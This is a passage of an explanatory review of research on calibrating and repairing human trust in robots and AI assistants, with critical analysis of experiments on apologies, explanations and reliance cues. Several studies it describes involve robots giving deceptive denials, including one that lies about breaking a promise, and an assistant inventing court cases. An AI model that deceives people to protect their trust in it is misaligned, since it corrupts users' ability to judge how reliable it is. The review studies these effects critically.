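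The researchers fitted a statistical model in which a person's trust is either high or low, and each outcome or message can change it. For simple deliveries, people with high trust always sent the robot and people with low trust sent it about half the time. A message that moved someone from low to high trust would therefore lower their score by between eight and nine points per simple delivery.

| After a failure, the robot gave | Chance that low trust became high | Chance that high trust stayed high |
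|---|---|---|
| A short explanation | 0% | 83% |
| A long explanation | 10% | 74% |
| An apology with a promise | 4% | 67% |
| A denial | 0% | 88% |

The researchers conclude that long explanations are best at repairing trust and denials are best at preserving it. These messages were also the most likely to bring people into the state that lost them more points under the experiment's scoring rule, or to keep them there. The researchers advise against denials that deceive people on ethical grounds, not because of the lost points.

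The percentages are also uncertain. Even if participants had sent the robot every time, it would have failed only about 240 times, or 60 times per message if the messages were equally common. A few choices could account for the difference between 4 and 10 percent.

After each trial, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10, and these ratings rose and fell with the trust that the researchers' model inferred from people's choices. This helps to show that the model measures trust. The researchers did not compare either measure with the robot's 75 percent success rate, but one result suggests that people misjudged the robot's reliability, because they sent it less often on complex deliveries although it was just as reliable on those.

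### A robot that admits its failures

Apologies can be useful even if the system doesn't improve, because they can alert people to a mistake. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot arm. The robot placed up to four pieces in each puzzle and the participant placed the other three. In the second, fourth and sixth puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds, put a triangle where another piece belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding a piece.

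The robot responded differently to each of its three failures. After one, it said nothing. After another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to make any fixes. After the remaining one, it named the failure, apologised and, if there was something to correct, corrected it. Participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot was after the first puzzle and after each failure.

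Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure and did not change significantly after that. At each of the last three measurements, the robot had failed in exactly half the puzzles and with about one piece in eight, so participants had no obvious reason to change their estimates of its reliability. But it is unclear how much trust the robot deserved. It was 50 percent reliable counting by puzzle and about 88 percent reliable counting by piece, so a rating of 5.69 could be too high by the first measure and about right by the second.

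After the wrong placements and failed grasps, participants trusted the robot more if it acknowledged the failure. When the robot froze, acknowledging it made no significant difference to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people mistook the pause for normal processing time, so the message may have pointed out a failure they would otherwise have tolerated.

Part of the higher trust was warranted. A robot that corrects its own mistake is better at the task than one that leaves it, and people can use even a vague warning to decide when to check. But trust did not differ significantly between the robot that fixed the mistake and the one that asked the participant to fix it, so the ratings may have reflected the acknowledgement more than the repair. Each participant also had one failure that the robot did not mention, so they couldn't assume that its silence meant all was well.

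Repeating one type of failure reduced perceived intelligence less than a mixture of types did, but only after the second failure. The paper's abstract reports the same effect for trust, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.36). The comparison was also small, with 18 people seeing one type of failure and 36 seeing all three. The paper's explanation is still plausible: people may attribute a repeated failure to one faulty part, and a fault they have seen before is easier to watch for.

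### Why trust can rise when the error rate stays the same

People's trust can grow without a repair message. *What Do the Face and Voice Reveal?* (Alzahrani, Nasir and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated sessions with NAO, a small humanoid robot. According to Tabatabaei and colleagues' summary, participants reported more trust over the sessions although the robot's error rate stayed constant. Their smiles and steadier vocal pitch were also consistent with growing trust.

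This is not necessarily overtrust, because people may have started with too little trust. A model that Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad (2026) build on in *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions* shows how that would work:

next trust = current trust + γ × (experience − current trust)

All the quantities lie between 0 and 1, and γ determines how quickly trust follows experience. In an early version of the model, everyone started with a trust of 0.5. If each session has an experience value of 0.8 and γ is 0.5, their trust rises to 0.65, then 0.73, then 0.76. Someone who starts at 0.95 falls towards 0.8 over the same sessions.

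If trust in a system rises beyond what its performance justifies, people may have become used to its errors. Patricia Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), provides some evidence of this from laboratory experiments on legal decisions and delivery planning, and from interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. People tolerated an AI's errors more as they became familiar with it, which Kahr notes "may not always be appropriate". Early experiences could also anchor people's behaviour, so that when the AI's performance changed, they relied on it too much or too little for a time.

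The interviews support a more favourable reading. The professionals' trust grew even though the tool remained imperfect, because they learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small adjustments. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite a study by Benford and colleagues in which professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they got better at anticipating its movements. Someone who knows when a system fails can reasonably be more willing to work with it, even if they expect it to fail as often as before.

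Suppose an AI planning tool is right 80 percent of the time throughout a year, and a planner's rating of their trust in it goes up. The rating alone does not show why, but other measurements could.

| Reason for the higher rating | Planner's forecast of the tool's accuracy | Wrong plans used unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The planner had underestimated the tool | Rises to about 80% | Probably more |
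| The planner has become too trusting | Rises well above 80% | More |
| The planner has learned to spot and fix errors | Ends near 80% | Fewer |

More than one of these can be true of the same person. A planner who has learned to fix the tool's usual mistakes may stop looking for unusual ones, and so catch most errors more reliably but miss rare ones more often. The interviews can't rule this out because professionals could report only what they noticed. The interviewees also had years of experience, so people who gave up on the tool early would not have been among them.

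People can learn to work around errors only if they can predict them or recognise them afterwards. Experienced planners can do this, and so can people who have a serial number to check. In the 400-person box task, participants could have learned that every third box would be wrong. The delivery robots failed at random, so participants could not have learned which deliveries to do by hand. If they came to trust those robots more, it was not because they had got better at predicting failures.

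### Data that would allow a reanalysis

Some of these experiments could still show whether repair messages led people to accept more errors. The researchers who ran the 400-person box task published their data and code. In that experiment, 320 people worked with a faulty robot, and each judged two wrong boxes after the first failure. People whose robot gave no message made 160 of those 640 decisions. If the records include each decision, a reanalysis could check whether people approved more wrong boxes after an apology or promise than after silence. Response times would also help, because someone who approves a box almost instantly has probably not read its number.

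The delivery study recorded every choice, outcome and message, and a trust rating after every trial. Researchers could use these data to calculate how many points people gained or lost in the next trial because of each message. They could also compare each participant's choices with the success rate that person had seen, which will have differed from 75 percent by chance.

In the puzzle experiment, the most useful record would be of what participants did about the misplaced triangle. One participant said such a failure "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". If others also doubted themselves, they may have left the piece where it was or tried to build around it. The time they took to correct it would show how long they deferred to the robot.

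Ratings and behaviour may differ in these data, as they did in the kitchen experiment. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), people guided a robot through a maze while it made mistakes at fixed points. In the game, they behaved as if they trusted a robot with a modern synthetic voice more than one with the default robot voice, but they reported the opposite in questionnaires. Kahr likewise found that trust and reliance develop differently over time.

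Without forecasts, a reanalysis could show that people approved more wrong boxes after an apology, but not whether they overestimated the robot or knew its failure rate and stopped checking anyway.

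## Experiments that try to correct trust in both directions

Most repair messages are meant to raise trust, whether or not it is too low. Some researchers have built systems that estimate whether a person relies on them too much or too little, then discourage or encourage reliance to match. The researchers compare people's decisions with the correct answers to check whether the change in reliance improved the decisions.

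### Detecting overtrust from people's choices

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) introduced cues that appear only when someone seems to trust a system too much or too little. Earlier designs mostly displayed a system's reliability continuously. Okamura and Yamada argue that without a prompt, people can keep trusting a system too much or too little. For example, someone who never uses a system gets no evidence that it has improved, and so has no reason to start using it.

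Their program infers trust from people's choices. It counts a choice as overtrust when a person leaves a task to the system but would be more likely to succeed by hand, and as undertrust when they do the task by hand but the system would be more likely to succeed. The cue appears if the person also made the same kind of choice in at least one of the previous two tasks.

This rule detects choices that hurt performance, which are not always due to miscalibrated trust. Suppose a drone is right 50 percent of the time and its operator 80 percent. An operator who thinks the drone is right 70 percent of the time overtrusts it by 20 points, but will still do the job by hand and never see a cue. Another operator may know exactly how reliable the drone is but rely on it because they underestimate their own skill, and the program will classify this as overtrust.

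In the experiment, people flew a simulated drone along a road. At each checkpoint, they either let it look for potholes or examined a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90 percent of the time until a thunderstorm after the sixth checkpoint cut its accuracy to 50 percent. An on-screen indicator showed the decline. Of the 194 participants, 116 got far enough to be included in the analysis.

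People who saw no cue inspected 15 percent of checkpoints by hand before the storm and 22 percent during it, which was not a significant change. Among those who saw the written cue "This choice might not be a good idea", the share rose from 17 to 63 percent. A warning sign, a falling tone and a cartoon drone had smaller effects.

During the storm, the group with the written cue detected potholes better than the group without one (*d′* of 0.92 versus 0.38). Here *d′* measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished damaged roads from sound ones, not how well people recognised the drone's mistakes. The group with the cue also got more inspections right (72 percent versus 60 percent), but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups.

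Switching to manual inspection is enough to explain the improvement. People inspecting by hand during the storm were right about 88 percent of the time, so someone who did 63 percent of inspections by hand and left the rest to the drone would get about 74 percent right. Participants could have switched by following the cue, without learning anything about the drone. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* says the experiment improved trust, but Okamura and Yamada recorded only choices and results.

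That experiment tested only overtrust. *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, by Okamura and Yamada, reports a second experiment with 70 people and concludes that the written cue corrected both overtrust and undertrust. Okamura's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (2020), gives the details. The weather changed twice, and the drone was right 88 percent of the time in good weather and 50 percent in bad. The table shows how often people inspected by hand.

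| Weather | Cue | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 23% | 28% | 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19% | 50% | 22% |
| Bad, good, bad | No | 46% | 32% | 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45% | 22% | 71% |

The evidence is weaker for undertrust than for overtrust. When good weather followed bad, people with the cue inspected by hand only slightly less often than people without it (22 percent compared with 26 or 32 percent). Okamura tested whether each group changed between periods, but a significant change in one group and not in another does not show that the groups differ.

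Undertrust also did little harm in this task. In a pre-test, people working by hand were right 83 percent of the time in good weather, so refusing to use the drone would have meant about five fewer correct inspections in 100. Always using it in bad weather would have meant about 29 fewer.

### Predicting whether a cue will help

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, criticise this detection rule because it counts people's wrong choices without considering which tasks they made them on. A person who has watched an AI misread one kind of image may distrust it only on similar images. Their program, Pred-RC, therefore predicts how likely a person is to hand over the current task, both with and without a cue, and compares each prediction with the AI's chance of success:

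gap = the size of (predicted chance of reliance − AI's chance of success)

Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of reading a distorted image correctly, and a cue would lower the chance that a person hands the image to the AI from 70 to 30 percent. The cue would narrow the gap between the two chances from 50 points to 10, so the program shows it.

Fukuchi and Yamada trained Pred-RC on the choices of 151 people who worked through 60 distorted images with an AI that was right half the time. When cues showing the AI's confidence appeared at random, people made worse decisions the fewer cues they saw. Pred-RC then chose when to show cues to 52 new participants, and seeing fewer made little difference to how well they decided. The random group came from the training data, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two conditions.

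Pred-RC's target is questionable. If an AI is right 70 percent of the time and a person 50 percent, and the person cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, they should hand over every task to the AI. Pred-RC would instead aim for them to hand over 70 percent of tasks. This probably mattered little here because the AI's estimated chance of success was usually close to 0 or 100 percent, but it could matter for a system whose errors are harder to predict.

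### Arguing for or against the advice

*Adjust for Trust*, by Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason, relies on self-reported trust. In the experiments, each participant answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Laypeople with university degrees answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The simulated AI was right 71 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone (67 percent for the laypeople and 74 percent for the doctors). A second version of the AI, used for the science questions, was right 64 percent of the time and overstated its confidence.

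Doctors' trust ratings predicted what they did next. They accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 percent otherwise.

If a person's trust was below 5, the AI supported its next answer with an explanation. If trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons its answer might be wrong. The table shows the ranges Srinivasan and Thomason report across the science and diagnosis tasks, compared with giving no explanation.

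| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance, down 13–31% | Over-reliance, down 10–23% |
| Over-reliance and under-reliance rates added together | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The 38 percent reduction is the best result for one type of explanation. Like the other figures, it covers only moments when trust was very low or very high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident AI.

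The combined error rate can also fall without people getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Consider a distrustful person with a *d′* of 1 who follows 16 percent of right advice and 2 percent of wrong advice. Their two error rates, 84 percent and 2 percent, add up to 86 percent. If an explanation only makes them less cautious, so that they follow 69 percent of right advice and 31 percent of wrong advice, the sum falls by 28 percent, to 62 percent, while their *d′* is still 1.

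The timing of explanations seems to matter. When the AI supported every answer with an explanation, the doctors' decisions became less accurate. A language model had written these explanations to be convincing whether the answer was right or wrong, so doctors who saw them every time saw many misleading ones. Showing both types of explanation, each only at the relevant level of trust, gave the highest accuracy across all cases where people and the AI initially disagreed.

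An explanation can change a person's trust, and so change which of their later decisions count as low-trust. This weakens the comparison, because people who still distrust the AI after several explanations may differ from people who distrust it without having seen any. Srinivasan and Thomason also pooled decisions, so persistently distrustful people counted for more. Averaging by person showed similar trends, but often with fewer than ten people in the low-trust or high-trust group.

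The thresholds of 5 and 8 also ignore the AI's accuracy, so they can't distinguish low trust from undertrust, and a person who rates an excellent AI at 9 will get reasons to doubt it. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with trustworthiness in future work. They used trust to decide when to intervene and people's decisions to measure the result, but didn't test whether trust itself ended up closer to what the AI deserved.

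In ordinary use, people would rarely rate their trust in an AI after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the history of each session, including how often the AI had been right. The best method's estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's ratings, and no method identified moments of low or high trust well.

### Explanations and stated probabilities

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people the same type of information with every answer instead of adapting to each person's trust. In one experiment, 100 students solved ten visual puzzles, most of them with an AI's help. In another, 80 students answered ten logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four, and assigned 20 students to each condition.

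The researchers measured how often people followed the AI's right answers and how often they recovered from its wrong ones. Recovery means rejecting the wrong answer and finding the right one, so replacing it with another wrong answer doesn't count.

| Task and information | Right answers followed | Recovery from wrong answers | Correct decisions | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 3.95 |
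| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.54 |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | – |
| Logic, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.45 |
| Logic, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.80 |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 4.00 |

On the puzzles, people who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer recovered from its errors 30 times, compared with 13 times for people who read an explanation. But each group had only 80 chances to recover, and recovery did not differ significantly across the four conditions with AI help (*p* = .055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, so the errors may have been easier to spot in one condition than in the other.

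The result was clearer on the logic questions, where people who read the AI's explanations made significantly more correct decisions than every other group. They also had the highest recovery rate, but the paper reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which suggests that one was copied by mistake. The probabilities were less useful here, perhaps because the AI often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers.

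Cohen and colleagues found no significant difference in trust ratings on the logic questions, although the share of correct decisions ranged from 47 to 72.5 percent. In a smaller study with 27 students, explanations of puzzle answers raised confidence but not accuracy.

### When warnings leave trust unchanged

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to detect and correct miscalibrated trust continuously during conversations with a chatbot. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. At each step, the software compared an estimate of the person's trust with an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1. The trust estimate depended mostly on whether the person accepted the chatbot's replies. The trustworthiness estimate changed when a hidden researcher recorded an improvement or a flaw, often one inserted on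 purpose.

If trust was too high by more than a small margin, the software displayed the warning "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If trust was too low, it displayed a general assurance that the system performs well, followed by "You can rely on it to improve efficiency."

These messages were the most frequent intervention, and they usually had no visible effect. The trust estimate stayed the same on 21 of the 26 steps where the software detected overtrust and showed only the warning. It also stayed the same on 19 of the 29 steps where the software rated trust as well calibrated and was supposed to show no message.

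The researchers tried correcting the chatbot's reply on six overtrust steps, and this narrowed or closed the gap between the person's trust and the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness on all six. It did so by raising the estimate, though the person's trust also rose on three of the steps. Fixing a system is a good way to make it deserve trust, but one corrected reply is little evidence that the next will be right.

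An automatic cue can itself encourage overtrust. The software initially set the chatbot's trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test. By that standard, all 15 people trusted the chatbot too little before it had answered any questions. The software's rule was therefore to encourage them to rely on it, although nobody had yet measured how well it did their tasks.

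Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of the software, not of its effects on people. The hidden researcher chose when to intervene, often after trust had fallen, so the results can't show what caused later changes.

### What people learn from the correct answer

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signs of an answer's accuracy affect trust before and after people find out if the answer is right. Each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer came with a confidence indicator, sources, both or neither. High and low confidence each appeared with both right and wrong answers, so people could not use the indicator to tell which answers were right.

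Before people knew the correct answer, the type of indicator had a small but significant effect on their trust (*p* = .0048). They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63. Once they learned the correct answer, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect (*p* = .115), and trust depended mainly on whether the chatbot had been right.

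Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The larger drop may be reasonable, because someone who expects a chatbot to be right three times in four should be more surprised by an error than by a success. In the robot box task, the first wrong box should have lowered an ideal observer's forecast by 15 percentage points, while a right one would have raised it by five. Trust ratings are not forecasts, but the larger drop alone doesn't show poor calibration.

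Warren and colleagues also conclude that errors reduce trust more when the chatbot has expressed high confidence. Part of this larger drop may be the loss of trust that the indicator had just created. Their experiment ended after one answer, so it can't show whether indicators would affect trust again on the next question.

Without correct answers to learn from, people may keep relying on a poor system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people's reliance on more and less helpful assistants diverged as they received feedback. In a second experiment without feedback, their reliance did not change systematically over repeated conversations, although their ratings of the assistants were somewhat sensitive to the difference in helpfulness. A lack of feedback may also help explain why people kept using the drone in the storm, since they were never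 told which inspections were correct.

### Few of these experiments include a repair

These experiments show that researchers can score a message by both the errors it prevents and the errors it causes, which most trust repair experiments do not do. But in most of the experiments in this section, the system makes mistakes throughout, and the cue or explanation concerns the current choice or the next answer and is not an attempt to repair trust after a failure. The results therefore don't show how an apology or promise would affect the same decisions.

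One condition in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments resembles an empty repair message. When trust was low, the AI displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although it did no extra reasoning. The message neither reduced the combined error rate nor made decisions more accurate. When trust was high, a ten-second pause for people to consider the advice did help, so the delay was useful only when it gave them time to think.

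The drone experiment with good, bad and then good weather comes closest to a full sequence of failure and recovery. People with the cue relied on the drone less when it became unreliable and more again when it recovered. People without the cue also ended near their baseline, but only because their reliance had hardly changed while the drone performed no better than chance.

After the storm, the cue told people who still inspected by hand that this might not be a good idea. The cue worked like a repair message, and it was accurate because the drone was reliable again. The program never encouraged people to use the drone while it was failing, so the experiment did not test whether encouragement would also have led them back to a failing drone.

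## When there is no single reliability for trust to match

Okamura and Yamada could tell whether their cue was accurate because they knew how often the drone was right in each kind of weather. Measuring calibration requires a success rate like this. But people also trust systems to be honest or to look after them, and neither has an obvious success rate. A general-purpose assistant also has a different success rate for every task.

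### Broken promises and deliberate choices

In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a tablet game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Both players shot asteroids for points over ten one-minute rounds. A player who received a power-up could blast every asteroid on the screen or freeze the opponent for 15 seconds. Blasting earned participants more points on average (90 versus 58), so freezing was mainly a way to frustrate the other player.

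The robot Echo promised not to freeze the participant, but broke that promise in round 3. It then either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied pressing the button. Participants received a power-up in the next round. Echo was frozen in return by 60 percent of those who had seen it celebrate and then deny pressing the button, compared with 14 percent of those who had heard it blame the wrong button and apologise. Yet after the game, the trust ratings of the group that retaliated most did not differ significantly from those of any other group.

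Sebo and colleagues draw on psychological research that suggests why a success rate may be the wrong standard here. People forgive a great mathematician for a mistake in addition, but most would remember a student who cheated in one exam out of 50 as a cheat rather than as "98 percent trustworthy".

One possible reply is to measure how often a system keeps its commitments:

share of commitments kept = times the system kept them ÷ times it could have broken them

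Echo's reliability depends on which rounds are counted. After its promise, Echo left the participant alone in seven of the eight remaining rounds, or 88 percent. But it could break the promise only when it held a power-up. Sebo and colleagues describe two such occasions, in rounds 3 and 8, and Echo kept its word on one of them, or 50 percent. The second figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to believe Echo's next promise, though two occasions are very little evidence. Counting only the opportunities to misbehave also helps explain the reaction to the cheating student, who may have had no chance to cheat in most of the other exams.

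This rate leaves out motive. A robot that hits the wrong button and one that celebrates have the same record, but people have more reason to expect the second to do it again. The rate also doesn't measure how much blame the robot deserves. One response that Sebo and colleagues classed as retaliation was "I wanted to get Echo back for lying to me", which expresses a wish to punish Echo, regardless of what the person expected it to do next. Other participants were keeping their own promises. Of the 20 who said they had promised not to freeze Echo, 90 percent never did, compared with 52 percent of the rest.

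Some judgements of honesty have right answers, however. Sebo and colleagues asked participants whether Echo had lied to them. Among those who had seen it celebrate, agreement that it had lied averaged 6.50 out of 7 if it then apologised and 5.05 if it denied pressing the button. The denial was another lie, so it seems to have made people's view of Echo's honesty less accurate.

A system can also lose trust by making a choice that people dislike. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), 44 students went on simulated military missions with a partner, either a human soldier or a four-legged robot, who led the way and warned of explosives. On each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The partner then said either "my sensor was too weak to detect the explosive" or that it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were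 losing time. Every student heard one explanation on each of two missions. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
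| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The pattern was the same for human and robot partners. By the usual standard, the explanation of the error was the better repair, because all three ratings rose. But a partner with a weak sensor will probably miss more explosives, so the rise in its ability rating is hard to justify. Some students distinguished between the partner and its sensor, although anyone who follows the partner depends on both. The drop in the benevolence rating after the other explanation makes more sense. Students were judging whether the partner would act in their best interest, and it had just admitted putting speed ahead of their safety. Kox and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people calibrate their trust.

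Researchers could test this by asking participants how often the partner will choose the safer route in the next ten conflicts between speed and safety. That question has a true answer, but the instructions leave open whether the partner should choose the safer route, because they called for an inspection that was both thorough and quick. Kox and colleagues think that soldiers might have minded the choice less than students did. Two people could therefore make the same accurate forecast and trust the partner to different degrees without either being miscalibrated.

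The experiment does not show how such differences affect reliance, because the students had to stay close to their partner whatever they thought of it. They also gave their last ratings before they knew whether the partner's next instruction was safe.

Other studies support measuring moral trust separately from trust in performance. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that integrity violations mainly reduced moral trust, while competence failures affected trust in the robot's performance. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), Nagy and colleagues had a robot repeatedly commit moral or performance violations in an online task, then apologise, deny, explain, offer compensation or say nothing. Moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than performance violations did, and compensation was the most effective repair.

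Compensation can make people better off even if the robot fails just as often. Suppose it fails in one task out of five and its partner loses 10 points each time. The average loss is 2 points per task. If the robot gives back 8 points after each failure, the average loss falls to 0.4 points. The partner then has good reason to be more willing to work with the robot, but a forecast of its failure rate should stay at 20 percent.

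### Apologies that serve a relationship

People also apologise to preserve a relationship. In their 2020 theory of human–robot teams, De Visser and colleagues call the goodwill that builds up between two partners "relationship equity". Helpful or friendly acts add to it, and harmful ones subtract from it. The idea comes partly from research on couples, in which a surplus of positive behaviour predicted better outcomes. Partners with plenty of equity can withstand a violation that would damage a worse relationship. On this view, a robot's apology can be worthwhile for the goodwill it preserves, even if the person learns nothing new from it about the robot's reliability.

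De Visser and colleagues still give calibration a role in their theory, predicting that calibrated trust will increase relationship equity and miscalibrated trust will reduce it. But goodwill that helps people tolerate violations may also make them slow to notice that a robot has got worse. In the theory, equity is the area under the curve of a running total of positive minus negative acts. Suppose a good delivery counts as +1 and a failed one as −1. After 20 good deliveries, the total is 20 and the area is 210. If the robot then fails every other time for the next 20 deliveries, the total stays near 20 but the area grows to 600, so equity nearly triples even though reliability has halved.

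The theory also predicts that partners with more equity will make fewer formal agreements, such as rules about checking each other's work. If so, people could supervise a charming robot less when it needs more supervision.

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research published from 2020 to 2023, describes three functions of an apology. The affective function is to comfort the recipient and restore their dignity. The regulatory function is to show that the offender knows the behaviour was wrong and accepts the standard it broke. The informative function is to reveal what happened and why, and the recipient can use this information to calibrate their trust.

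In their example, a server distracted by a phone spills coffee on a customer's book. Saying "I feel truly awful" offers comfort, and calling the distraction irresponsible affirms a standard. By admitting to looking at the phone, the server tells the customer what caused the spill. The server then puts the phone away, which makes another spill less likely. An apology that only offered comfort and affirmed a standard could still be good, but an experimenter who judged it by the accuracy of the customer's forecasts would miss why.

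Experimenters can ask people how frustrated they are and how many of the system's next ten actions they expect to succeed. If an apology from an 80 percent reliable robot reduces frustration and leaves forecasts at 80 percent, it has comforted people without misleading them. If forecasts rise to 95 percent, it has also misled them. Harland and colleagues cite an experiment in which an apology restored a robot's likeability but did little for its perceived intelligence, so an apology can improve how people feel about a system without much changing how capable they think it is. But Quinn cites research in which politeness made a system seem more reliable, so forecasts are worth collecting even when the apology is only meant to comfort.

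### Many tasks, many reliabilities

In the doctoral dissertation *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, Kox (2025) argues that calibration can never be perfect, partly because a system's trustworthiness is not perfectly defined. People who expect accurate medical advice from a medical system do not expect accurate legal advice from it, and a self-driving car may do much worse in bad weather or where road markings have faded.

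The problem is greater for a general-purpose assistant. Suppose one is right 95 percent of the time when it translates and 55 percent of the time when it cites court cases. Someone who asks for four translations for every court case will find it right 87 percent of the time, and someone with the reverse ratio will find it right 63 percent of the time. A new version of the model may change all these figures, and researchers would then also have to choose between current and cumulative reliability.

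Users often cannot check the answers either. *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Draper and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation, which philosophers call epistemic dependence. In an online simulation, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser whose advice they could not verify. For some, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the condition, an AI flagged the problem automatically, the AI found it when the adviser asked for a check, or the adviser found it in a rule book. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

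The adviser's mistake lowered ratings of the adviser's expertise, integrity and benevolence, and made people less willing to return. Trust in the AI did not differ significantly between people who saw it catch a mistake and people who saw it approve a valid schedule. Catching a mistake should have raised trust more, because an AI that approves everything would also approve a valid schedule. Only 109 people saw an AI, so the study could have missed a small difference. An earlier version with 77 participants suggested that advisers who chose to consult the AI might seem less expert, but the larger study found no significant effect of how the AI became involved.

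The AI was right whenever it intervened, so the study can't show how people would respond to AI errors. It does show that "the reliability of the advice" can mean at least three things: how often the adviser is right without the AI, how often the AI is right, and how often the two produce a valid schedule together. An adviser who misses errors deserves less trust as an individual, even if the AI catches every one.

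According to *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), research on decision support mostly explains how people come to trust a system and is less help in judging whether they should rely on a particular recommendation. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes conditions people can consider without knowing the right answer: whether the system has demonstrated its reliability, whether that evidence applies to the subject in question, and whether the system is open about its limits. If the system fails these conditions, people are right to withhold their trust.

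This suggests measuring calibration separately for each type of task. Researchers can test an assistant on legal questions with known answers, ask users to forecast its accuracy on such questions, and do the same for translation. Only the researchers need to know which answers are right.

In the next example, the assistant invents a court case and then gives a general apology. The signed gaps are in percentage points.

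| | Translation | Court cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy throughout | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Forecast before the failure | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Forecast after the failure | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Forecast after the apology | 85% | 65% | 75% |
| Gap after the failure | −25 | −5 | −15 |
| Gap after the apology | −10 | +10 | 0 |

The apology corrected much of the undertrust in the assistant's translations, but it also turned slight undertrust in its legal citations into overtrust. The repair looks perfect only when judged by the averages. An explanation that the assistant often invents court cases but rarely mistranslates could have raised the forecast for translation without raising the one for citations.

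People may find it hard to keep such forecasts separate. De Visser and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment in which operators supervised four drones that identified targets automatically. In some conditions all four were always right, and in others one was right only 70 percent of the time. Operators who knew each drone's accuracy trusted the faulty one least. But they also trusted the three perfect drones less, and checked them more, than operators whose drones were all perfect. De Visser and colleagues call this a system-wide trust effect. Operators who didn't know the accuracy figures showed no significant difference in trust between the drones.

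The informed operators' extra caution was a mistake because they knew that the other drones were perfect. With an assistant, some spillover is reasonable because the same model answers every question, so an invented court case may be a sign that it invents other things too. How much is reasonable depends on how strongly its errors on different tasks are correlated, which researchers can measure.

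They also have to decide where one task type ends and another begins. Broad types hide differences in accuracy between tasks, but narrow ones leave too few test questions to estimate accuracy well. If an assistant answers 8 out of 10 questions of one type correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 94 percent. If it answers 80 out of 100 correctly, the range narrows to 71 to 87 percent.

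### When nobody can say what a right answer is

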